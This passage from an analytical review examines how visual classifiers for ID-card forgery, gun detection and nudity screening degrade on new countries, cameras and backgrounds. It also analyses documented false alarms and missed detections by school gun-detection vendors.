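Panama's cards were the hardest to check in both tracks of the competition. Tapia and colleagues blame the absence of Panamanian cards from the Track 1 training images. That is plausible, but Track 2 entrants may have had Panamanian cards to train on, so the cards themselves could also be harder to check.

Tapia and Busch (2025), in *Can Foundation Models Generalise the Presentation Attack Detection Capabilities on ID Cards?*, tested whether foundation models cope better with unfamiliar documents. These models learn general visual features from huge collections of images, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. The main experiment tested detectors on a new kind of attack rather than a new country, although the paper discusses new countries at length. The researchers trained each detector on real Chilean cards and two kinds of attack, then tested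 it on the third. They left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer to tell genuine cards from attacks. The table gives the equal error rates (EERs).

| Model | Altered cards unseen | Prints unseen | Screens unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 4.3% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| CLIP, large | 12.9% | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| ResNet101, an older network | 13.8% | 24.8% | 24.0% |

DINOv2 was clearly the best of the models, but it still performed poorly on unfamiliar prints and screens. To let through only 1% of these attacks, it would have had to reject more than 70% of genuine cards. Das and colleagues quote only the 4.3% in their survey, which gives too favourable a picture. The paper's text gives 1.28% and 2.73% as the EERs for prints and screens after further training, but in the table these are rejection rates from the test on altered cards. The EERs for prints and screens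 stayed at about 15%.

A second experiment used IDNet cards from Finland, Spain and Slovakia. The best EER was 27.9%, compared with 6.3% on the Chilean cards. The paper does not make clear whether the detector behind the IDNet figure was trained on Chilean cards. That would explain the higher error, because the same DINOv2 model had scored between 6% and 15% on IDNet even when one kind of IDNet attack was missing from its training. If so, the increase from 6% to 28% reflects the combined effect of new countries, synthetic cards instead of real ones, and digital edits instead of physical forgeries.

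Tapia and Busch then averaged DINOv2's scores with those of DenseNet, an older network, and report that this reduced the EER on IDNet to 8.25%. This figure is doubtful. They list DenseNet's EER on IDNet as 15.65%, but that is its result on the Chilean cards. Its EER on IDNet was 37.24%. Averaging the scores of two detectors with EERs of 28% and 37% could help if they made very different mistakes, but a drop to 8% would be surprising. Das and colleagues repeat the 8.25% figure without comment.

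A more practical approach is to collect a few cards from the new country. Rocamora, Espín and Tapia (2024), in *Few-Shot Learning*, used a prototypical network, which turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x). For each class k, genuine or attack, the network averages the lists of a few labelled examples to get a prototype:

c_k = average of f(x) over the examples of class k

It then assigns a new image to the class whose prototype is nearer. The operator can add a country by supplying examples from it, without retraining the whole network.

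The researchers started with cards from Spain and Chile and added Argentina and Costa Rica. They report competitive performance with as few as five identities and under 100 images per new country. But all the "genuine" cards were mock-ups the team printed on plastic, and the only attacks were photographs of screens. Real cards from a new country would differ in layout, material and printing. In this test the layout changed, but the material and probably the printing stayed the same.

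A later study by Rocamora and others used real cards from Chile, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. According to Das and colleagues, its detector had an average equal error rate (EER) of 3.1% with 50 identities from a new country, and rejected 2.8% of genuine cards when set to accept 5% of attacks. This is the strongest evidence that a detector can work on a new country's cards with few examples from that country. However, the study covers only print and screen attacks, and all four countries are Spanish-speaking, so a country with a different script could need more examples.

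A bank entering a new country can realistically get fifty identities, because its first customers give it genuine cards. If the law and those customers allow, it can print or display copies for testing. This puts it in a much better position than a school with a gun detector.

Das and colleagues describe another approach, which is to look for groups of suspiciously similar documents. Li and colleagues adapted DINOv2 using only US cards, then applied it to 20,448 real Canadian ones. By grouping cards with similar features, they found 276 cases of physical fraud, of which the existing detectors had missed 222. Those detectors may have caught other cases that the grouping did not reveal, so their miss rate for all fraud may not be 80%. The result shows that features learned in one country can be useful in another, even without labelled examples of the new forgeries.

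The effect of a new camera is less well measured than that of a new country. The competition images vary in lighting and resolution, but Tapia and colleagues break the results down only by country and kind of attack. Das and colleagues used four devices but report one combined score. RSCID, a collection of 1,104 images of mock student cards, is better suited to the question because one part was captured with consumer phones and scanners and the other with higher-quality devices, so researchers can train on one part and test on the other. However, the printers also differ between the two parts, so a drop in accuracy could come from the cameras or from the forgeries.

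### Digital edits

An applicant can also submit a photograph that someone has edited digitally. This involves no second print or screen, so the image lacks the traces these would leave, and detectors that rely on them can't identify the forgery.

According to Ruiz and colleagues, FantasyID, a public dataset from 2025, is built from 362 invented cards based on 13 templates in ten languages, with photographs of real people from public face databases. Its creators printed the cards on plastic and captured each one with two phones and a scanner, which gave 1,086 genuine images. They then used AI tools to replace faces or change text in those images. Because each edited image is made from a genuine one, a detector cannot succeed merely by recognizing a different camera or card material.

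The DeepID challenge in 2025 tested 26 teams on FantasyID and on a private set of 20,000 real identity documents. Das and colleagues report the results as half total error rates, which average the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine images rejected, so guessing scores 50%. General-purpose detectors of edited images had error rates of about 24% to 31% on changed text and 37% to 58% on replaced faces. The more successful teams started with such detectors and added further training. Das and colleagues single out one team as strong on FantasyID, but a different team did best on the real documents.

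No team could reliably locate small, well-blended changes to text. The organisers measured this by the correlation between the pixels a system marked as edited and those that were edited, and every team scored close to zero on these changes. A changed date of birth is this kind of edit, and it may matter as much to a bank as a changed face.

Good performance on digital edits does not seem to carry over to physical forgeries. Sunlight and EdgeDoc, both from the DeepID challenge, are two of the three specialised detectors that did no better than guessing on the printed cards in Das and colleagues' test. A bank that accepts both camera captures and uploaded files therefore has to test its system on each separately.

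Low resolution may also limit detection of small edits. Das and colleagues cite a comparison of VLMs on FantasyID's text changes in which GPT-4o did best, two models fine-tuned to detect image manipulation failed, and image resolution was critical. In the PAD-ID Card competition, most teams that described their image sizes shrank each card to between 224 and 384 pixels a side. At 384 pixels, a letter two millimetres wide on a standard card is about nine pixels wide, so shrinking images this much may remove the evidence that a letter was changed.

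## How far do backgrounds and context decide the verdict?

A document checker can respond to laminate instead of signs of forgery, and a gun classifier can respond to the look of a film still instead of the gun. Backgrounds are the most studied of these misleading cues. If most of the guns in a classifier's training images appeared on streets, it may treat a street as evidence of a gun. It could then miss a gun in a kitchen or raise a false alarm on an ordinary street.

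Accuracy can fall on photographs from new places for reasons other than the background. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial service that recognized a cow in a pasture but not one on a beach. The photographs showed different cows, so size, angle or light could also explain the result. To show that the background matters, researchers have to keep the object the same, change the background and compare the verdicts.

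### From wildlife cameras to background swaps

Beery and colleagues studied automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. Its error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones, although the species were the same and their overall mix was similar.

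They then repeated the test with pictures cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background. The error rate was 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, which had been 22 percentage points, but error still more than doubled at new sites. The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from backgrounds, because the sites also differed in lighting and type of camera, and cropping enlarges the animal as well as removing its surroundings. Researchers still use these images to test how well classifiers work in new places, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

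Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a more controlled test. They took photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and musical instruments, cut out the objects with software and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background came from another picture of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In the other version, it came from a random class. The measure of background reliance is the difference between the two:

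background gap = accuracy with a same-class background − accuracy with a random-class background

The table gives the accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
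| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two versions are almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but the second's background gap is more than twice as large. Across the study's models, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. A preliminary check did not explain the difference.

The middle row is an important control because accuracy fell by 14 points for the first version before the background pointed to the wrong class. Part of that loss probably came from cutting and pasting, which leaves ragged edges and traces of the old scene. Someone who compared only the original photographs with the random backgrounds would have attributed a loss of 20 points to backgrounds instead of 6.

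Xiao and colleagues also reported that about 35% of the images needed their backgrounds for a correct verdict. They counted images that a model classified correctly in the original but not after the object was pasted onto a random background. Here too, the pasting itself must have caused some of the errors, so 35% is probably too high.

Backgrounds alone also carried a lot of information. Models trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, classified ordinary photographs correctly about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. One insect background led a model to answer "insect" for up to 52% of the non-insect objects pasted onto it, though most backgrounds had much less effect. A fixed security camera has the same background all day, so a detector that does well on average could still do badly on one camera.

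### An average can hide a failing group

Suppose a gun classifier is tested on 10,000 images, half of which show a gun. Most of the images with guns were taken on streets, and most of those without guns were taken in homes. The results below are invented.

| | Street | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | 4,800 images, 98% correct | 200 images, 40% correct |
| No gun | 200 images, 90% correct | 4,800 images, 99% correct |

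The classifier scores well overall, with 97.2% accuracy, 95.7% recall and a 1.4% false positive rate, but it misses 60% of the guns in homes. If half the guns on a platform appeared in homes and nothing else changed, recall would fall to 69%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 40% for guns in homes.

The four cells alone don't prove that the home setting causes the misses, because the guns in those pictures may also be smaller or darker. The tester would settle this by pasting the same guns from street photographs into home photographs, and also into other street photographs to measure the effect of pasting itself. The tester also needs enough pictures in the rare cell. With 200, the true figure is probably between 33% and 47%, but with 20 it could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

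Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a well-known test with this structure, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It contains photographs of birds pasted onto scenes of water or land, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most birds in the training images appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

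After standard training, average accuracy was 97.3% but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a 40% error rate in this group would lower the average by only half a point.

The researchers then trained models to reduce the worst group's error instead of the average error. In the notation used earlier, this method, group DRO, minimizes

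R_worst(f) = max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

At first it raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, including all 56 rare ones, which leaves no training error to reduce. When the researchers also stopped training before the network could memorize the images, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% and average accuracy fell to 93.2%.

Backgrounds may not explain all of the errors in the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes the known mistake that Waterbirds labels three landbird species as waterbirds. When one of these birds appears on land, a model that correctly answers "landbird" is marked wrong. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, report a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% for an ordinary model on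 the corrected data. Their training also differed from that of Sagawa and colleagues, so the corrected labels may account for only part of the improvement.

### What happens without counterexamples?

Misuse datasets may contain no examples of some combinations of object and background, such as a gun in a classroom. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested this by removing all waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the Waterbirds training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

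| Training method | With the rare groups | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |

Standard training did far worse without the two rare groups, although they contain only 240 images, or 5% of the training set. Group DRO and DFR need examples of the rare combinations, and without any, both methods did worse than standard training.

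Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing combinations of bird and background. One person spent about four hours marking the bird in 287 pictures, on a grid of 16 × 16 patches. A small network learned from these to find the bird in every training image. Software then removed each bird, filled the hole and pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered the score by only about two points, so the filling did not need to be realistic.

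In a second test, with computer-generated pictures of cars and trucks, worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with standard training and 87.2% with AutoBackSwap. The test was unusually hard because each type of vehicle appeared only in certain settings during training, and the researchers swapped those settings in the test images.

It isn't clear how well this would work for guns in security footage. AutoBackSwap did much worse when the labels missed the edges of the bird, and guns take up much less of the image. In the real-crime frames in *CCTV-Gun*, a typical handgun would fill only about one patch of the grid. Developers would also have to decide whether to treat the person holding the gun as part of the object or the background.

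### Do large vision-language models still rely on backgrounds?

Recent tests suggest that training on larger and more varied image collections reduces the effect of backgrounds and context but does not remove it.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and varied how badly the two matched. To measure the mismatch, they used the list of weights, u, that a trained classifier assigns to each class. The distance between classes i and j is

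D(i, j) = 1 − cos(u_i, u_j)

They averaged this over ten classifiers. The distance is small for related classes, such as two kinds of bird, and large for a bird pasted into a scene from which they had removed a television.

In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, with a drop of about 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched backgrounds. CLIP, which many of the content classifiers described earlier are built on, followed the same pattern. The comparison is fairer than one with the original photographs because every picture in it is a composite. But the result depends on the measure of mismatch, and distances based on word meanings gave different curves.

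Natural scenes caused most of the decline, while in human environments accuracy more often rose with the mismatch. Schools, streets and homes are human environments, so mismatched backgrounds may reduce gun detectors' accuracy by less than the average.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested three large models on Waterbirds without training them on it. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM 3 and 70.6% for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. They had told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background, and it did significantly worse without that instruction. This is fairly direct evidence that backgrounds influenced its answers, and suggests that operators can reduce the problem by changing the prompt.

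CLIP's low score is harder to interpret because "waterbird" and "landbird" are unusual labels, and a model that could identify every species might still sort them wrongly. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in different landscapes, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 80% to 92%. A model's robustness with familiar subjects such as dogs is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with less familiar ones.

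Janouskova and colleagues report that SigLIP2, another large model that matches images with text, was 92.0% accurate on animals photographed in their common settings and 82.4% accurate on the same kinds of animal in rare settings. Cropping the pictures to the animal narrowed the gap only from 9.5 points to 7.9. The crops still contain some background, but the photographs from rare settings are probably also harder for other reasons.

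Neither Roder and Schweighofer nor Janouskova and colleagues tested the large commercial models that a platform might use to screen content. Those models may be less sensitive to backgrounds, but an operator would have to test this on images like its own.

A test can also change the surroundings by degrees. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to add 14 changes in weather and style, such as snow, fog and cartoon drawing, at five levels of severity. They define a model's failure point for an image as the lowest severity s at which its verdict on the altered image X(s) is wrong:

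failure point = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ correct class}

Errors increased gradually as snow got heavier, while many of the errors caused by the cartoon style appeared at about the same severity level. The ranking of models also changed with severity. One model was the best of its group on mildly painted images but fell behind on heavily painted ones. A buyer who tested cameras only in light snow could therefore choose the wrong detector for a severe winter. However, snow and fog cover the object as well as the background, so these changes aren't background swaps.

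### What is known about guns, nudity and documents?

The numbers in this section so far come from experiments on recognizing animals, vehicles and everyday objects, which did not test gun detectors, nudity classifiers or document checkers. The experiments make it likely that misuse classifiers rely on backgrounds to some degree, but they can't be used to estimate how many guns or forgeries a particular system would miss as a result.

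Some researchers have deliberately given gun detectors one kind of context, the person's posture. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary detector on 400 images, and it mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for guns. They argue that people hold guns in a distinctive way. They show one picture in which pose information removes a false alarm caused by a book, and another in which it helps find a missed gun.

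Two pictures can't show how often pose helps. A person aiming a camera or a drill may stand much like someone aiming a gun, while someone carrying a gun at their side may stand differently. A controlled test would be easy to stage, with an actor repeating the same movements in several rooms while holding a replica gun, a phone or nothing. This would vary the object, the pose and the background separately, without cutting and pasting images.

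For nudity classifiers, the features to vary include skin tone, gender and clothing as well as the background. Sagawa and colleagues found a strong demographic effect in a different task, recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst-performing group was 41.1%. Similarly, if most of the prohibited images in a nudity classifier's training data showed women, the classifier might flag women in swimwear more often than men in swimwear.

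To test for this, an auditor could compare false positive rates for men and women with similar clothing, poses and settings. The match would never be exact, because the photographs would show different people. An image generator could produce closer pairs, but a classifier may react differently to generated pictures than to photographs, as *UnsafeBench* showed.

Document checks need a different division between object and context. The texture of a printed copy is part of the evidence that a card is forged, so a test should preserve it. The desk, the phone and the lamination should not affect the verdict. The FantasyID dataset controls for these in digital edits. For physical forgeries, testers could laminate both the genuine cards and the copies and photograph them with the same phone on the same desk. A detector that relied on lamination to recognize genuine cards would then do much worse.

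### When context is valid evidence

Removing the background can also make a classifier worse. A gun-shaped object in a toy shop is probably a toy. A policy that prohibits nudity elsewhere may permit it in a clinic or a museum. Human reviewers use these cues, so a classifier that ignored them would have less information than they do.

To measure this effect, Janouskova and colleagues used a detector to find the main object in each picture, then compared SigLIP2's accuracy on the whole picture, on the object alone and on a combination of the two.

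| Test images | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Animals in common settings | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| Animals in rare settings | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen for being difficult | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

Cropping lowered accuracy by five points on ordinary photographs but raised it by nearly four on the difficult ones. It also lowered accuracy on mushrooms, whose surroundings help identify them because many species grow only in certain habitats. Some of the loss may come from crops that missed the object, which would make context look more useful than it is.

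The researchers combine the two by using the crop's verdict if the model is confident enough about it and the whole picture's verdict otherwise. This was more accurate than either alone on all four sets. Part of the improvement may come from giving the model two chances, but the result suggests that developers don't have to choose between ignoring context and trusting it completely.

The odds rule used earlier to calculate precision also shows how much weight context should have. The odds that a gun-shaped object is a real gun are

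odds of a real gun = odds for that kind of place × how many times likelier its appearance is for a real gun than for a toy

Suppose there is one real gun for every 10,000 toy guns in toy shops, and one for every ten toy guns on the street. In a blurred picture, a real gun might be 20 times more likely than a toy to look like the object shown. The probability that the object is a real gun is then about 0.2% in the shop and 67% on the street, so the place should decide the verdict. If a sharp picture raises that ratio to 100,000, the probability is 91% in the shop and over 99.9% on the street, so the place should hardly matter.

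Testers can tell useful context from spurious context by putting both clear and ambiguous objects into different settings. Context is probably useful if it changes the verdict mainly on the ambiguous objects. If a school background makes a detector miss a gun in plain view, the detector is relying on context too much.

Researchers can also show the classifier the context by itself. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the verdict when the object is absent. Their best-known example is the hummingbird feeder, which was fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures. Four classifiers labeled photographs of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder. The researchers found 322 such features across 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For a gun detector,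 the equivalent test would use photographs of holsters, shooting ranges or gun shops with no gun in view. A school's own gun-free footage can also be used to test for false alarms.

The link between context and label also has to hold in deployment. Toy shops everywhere contain mostly toys, but most of the guns in one early dataset appeared in film stills only because of how its creators collected the pictures. To check whether the link holds, an operator needs labelled images from its own setting, including some that don't fit the usual pattern.

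In content screening, moving an object to a new background can change the correct label. A policy might permit a nude body in a clinic but prohibit it in a bedroom, so a classifier would be right to change its verdict when the background changes. Testers therefore have to relabel each new picture under the policy, though this is rarely necessary for gun detection.

### Why heat maps are weaker evidence

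A heat map colours the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced a model's verdict most. Vendors and researchers can make one from a single image, without cutting anything out. Even if the colour is on a gun, the detector may not have recognized the gun.

But a heat map doesn't show what would happen if the background changed. A model may depend on both the gun and the street, and a map that highlights the gun doesn't show that the verdict would change if the same gun were in a kitchen. Neuhaus and colleagues note that researchers have had mixed success in finding spurious features with such methods, and that some have questioned whether the maps are reliable at all.

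Bersch and colleagues found a related problem inside a vision transformer, a model that divides a picture into patches and then combines information from them. In some of its errors, many patches contained evidence for the correct object, but the final verdict was still wrong. A map of that evidence would have highlighted the right object and falsely reassured anyone checking the verdict.

Heat maps are more useful for deciding what to test than for confirming what caused a verdict. Neuhaus and colleagues showed a reviewer heat maps alongside typical training images and pictures generated to bring out particular features. The reviewer checked all 1,000 classes in 13 hours, at about 45 seconds each. The researchers then ran the classifiers on real photographs that contained the suspected feature but not the object, which confirmed that the feature alone could produce the verdict.

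## What do the records of deployed systems show?

Outsiders rarely have the access to run controlled tests on deployed systems, so the public evidence comes mainly from news reports, lawsuits and a few official reviews. Most of it concerns gun detection in American schools.

A failure can have four causes. The software may misjudge an object in plain view, or the object may be outside the camera's view. The person who checks an alert may make the wrong decision, or the people who respond may act wrongly after a correct decision. The table classifies three well-documented cases by cause.

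| | Antioch High School, Tennessee | Kenwood High School, Maryland | Lawton Chiles Middle School, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 |
| Event | No alert before a fatal shooting | Alert on a student with a bag of Doritos | Alert on a student with a clarinet |
| Classifier | Disputed | Wrong | Wrong |
| Object in view | No, or too far away | Yes | Yes |
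| Human check | No alert to check | Vendor's staff passed it on, district's staff cancelled it | Vendor's staff passed it on |
| Response | No alert to respond to | Police stopped four students after the cancellation | Lockdown and police search |

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's software flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

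The students sued Omnilert, school officials and the police in November 2026. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), their complaint alleges that eight officers ran at them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how a cancelled alert could still bring the police. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. Staff told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but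 there were no attendance logs to confirm it.

The most dangerous failure was the response, but a classifier error led to it. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and a company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag. The alert came well after sunset, and test images may not include shiny bags under artificial light. This does not prove that distribution shift caused the error, because detectors also make occasional mistakes on familiar images.

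Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the complaint also alleges the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. One false alarm is consistent with a reliable 90% score, since one in ten such alerts should be false. But if most of the district's alerts had similar scores, far more of them should have involved a gun than the inspector general's figures suggest.

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology. The superintendent agreed that it "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting people who could check it. This is fair for the district's own check, which reached the right answer in two minutes, but less convincing for the earlier check, because Omnilert's monitoring staff had reviewed the image and forwarded it.

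Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general reported that the system "did not show any bias", since the software detects objects and does not use race. That reason is weak because a classifier can have different error rates for different groups without receiving race as an input, as the experiment on blond hair showed for gender. A proper check would compare false alarms between groups, adjusting for how often each group appears on camera.

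### How many alerts were real?

The inspector general also provided some of the few published figures on alerts: Omnilert had sent the district's staff thousands since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews adds that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Newsweek produced that article with an AI assistant, so the 96% figure may be unreliable. If both figures are right, fewer than one in 2,500 of the initial flags required a call to the police.

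The students' complaint cites the same investigation to support its claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this overstates the error rate, because some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects worth inspecting. A detector that flags a realistic replica has recognized the shape correctly, even if the replica doesn't require a police response.

A police response does not prove there was a gun either. In November 2025, an alert at another school in the district led staff to relocate students, and police found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

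The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the software raises a flag. If "thousands" means 5,000 alerts over two years, the software made about 125,000 initial flags, or 170 a day. The district says it has over 7,000 cameras on the system, while the inspector general counted 9,500. Each camera would therefore have produced an average of one flag every six to eight weeks.

That is far below the 420,000 false alarms a day calculated earlier for a published detector on 7,000 cameras. Omnilert's software may be more accurate on ordinary footage, or it may combine repeated detections of the same object into one flag. It may also use a stricter threshold, which would make it miss more guns. The inspector general's figures cover only alerts, so they aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

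### The shooting in Nashville

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one student and then himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alert before the shooting.

District officials attributed this to the shooter's distance from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible, CNN's Musa reported. In a later statement to WPLN News, Omnilert said that the district had installed its software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of those cameras was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part of the room. The company also understood that the shooter had kept the gun hidden until he used it.

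If the camera was pointing elsewhere, no image classifier could have found the gun. If the gun was in the picture but too small to recognize, the detector failed in the same way as those in *CCTV-Gun*. The footage from the cafeteria camera could show which of these happened.

To show that its software worked, Omnilert points out that the same camera later flagged police officers' drawn guns. This shows that the system was running and could recognize some weapons. It is weak evidence that the system could recognize a handgun farther from the camera, and Omnilert does not say how many of the officers' guns the software missed.

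Partial coverage is common, and cost is one likely reason. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems, four of which used AI on camera footage. Districts typically select a subset of a school's cameras and pay $100 to $300 a year for each one. The chance of catching a gun is then

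chance of an alert = chance that a covered camera sees the gun × recall on guns it sees

If a school's detector finds 90% of the guns that appear on its cameras, but only a quarter of visible guns appear on one, the school would catch 22.5% of visible guns. A quarter of the cameras could cover much more than a quarter of the risk if the school chose the busiest places, but the 90% recall figure would still overstate the protection.

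Even a prompt alert might have changed little. The shooter fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark. Omnilert claims in a press release that its staff can verify a detection in as little as three seconds and activate a response in two more. At that speed, the alert would have gone out about five seconds after the gun became visible, which might have helped people elsewhere in the building more than those in the cafeteria.

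### A clarinet in Florida

On December 9, 2025, software from the security company ZeroEyes flagged a student in a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School. According to the police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), he was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day and holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

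ZeroEyes' staff review every detection before it becomes an alert, and they passed this one on. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then reviewed the footage more closely and told the officer that the suspected weapon was probably an instrument.

Here the costume and posture seem to have misled a person as well as the software, though such context can help identify an unclear object. The dispatchers' correction suggests that the footage was detailed enough for someone to identify a clarinet, at least with more time or more frames.

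In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He argued that sending the police was better than not sending them, and that school officials want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt". The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended.

This argument depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If p is the probability that the object is a gun, sending an alert has the lower expected cost when

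p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed gun)

If missing a gun is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a reviewer should send an alert whenever the probability of a gun exceeds 1%. Under that rule, most alerts could be false even if reviewers made no mistakes.

But the Kenwood case shows that a false alarm can put armed officers in front of a frightened teenager, and a company may give that harm too little weight. Repeated false alarms can also make people slower to react to a real one. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned the Post about this "alarm fatigue".

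### Should a person review every alert?

The Maryland Center for School Safety considers it necessary for a person to verify every alert because no system is completely accurate and alerts for harmless objects are "not uncommon". The Baltimore County figures support this. Filtering removed 96% of flags, and without it the district would have received 25 times as many alerts. It is unclear how much of this filtering Omnilert's staff did and how much the software did by applying a threshold.

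Human review is also expensive. Matthews reports that the district set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service. If the district's three-year, $2.6 million contract includes this money, monitoring accounts for nearly two thirds of the cost.

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that a reviewer who receives a computer's gun alert and has only seconds to decide will err on the side of calling the object a weapon. The vendors' reviewers did forward both the Doritos alert and the clarinet alert. But the false alarms they reject don't make the news, so these two cases can't show how often reviewers are wrong.

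Reviewers can remove false alarms, but they can't catch guns that the software missed. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy, but it also means nobody there is watching for missed weapons.

In Baltimore County, principals and other staff received alerts "for awareness" at the same time as the officials whose job was to check them. If the district had waited for the check before alerting staff, the principal would probably never have seen the Kenwood alert. But waiting would also delay a school's warning about a real gun. In this case, the delay would have been about two minutes.

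### What vendors claim

ZeroEyes describes its record in three different ways. A spokesperson told the Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, while a statement to Undark referred to more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". The company's brochure, *World-Class Gun Detection Is Not a Checkbox*, mentions over 1,000 "real-world dispatches". Most people wouldn't call a fake gun a weapon, and dispatches could include false alarms such as the one over a clarinet. None of these figures comes with the number of false alarms or missed guns, so buyers can't use them to calculate precision or recall.

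The brochure also states that ZeroEyes does not train directly on customers' footage, because this would bias the software towards particular buildings and cameras. Its staff stage realistic scenes instead. Varied scenes could well help a detector work at new sites, but in *CCTV-Gun*, detectors trained only on staged scenes nearly failed on footage of real crimes. Buyers should therefore ask for results on real footage.

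According to Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, the Florida district pays $250,000 for ZeroEyes' service and calls it an effective deterrent, but gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats. Jacobs adds that ZeroEyes has published little data on accuracy or false positives and that few independent evaluations exist.

A student wounded at Antioch sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company knew of significant limitations in its system. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that the complaint quotes marketing that promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". The complaint also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose the effects of camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has ruled on these allegations. Omnilert says that the system did not malfunction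 and that it recommends using the system alongside other security measures.

Evolv makes a different kind of detector, a scanner that people walk through at an entrance. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through one before stabbing a classmate. In a 2024 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the company accepted a ban on making unsupported claims about its products.

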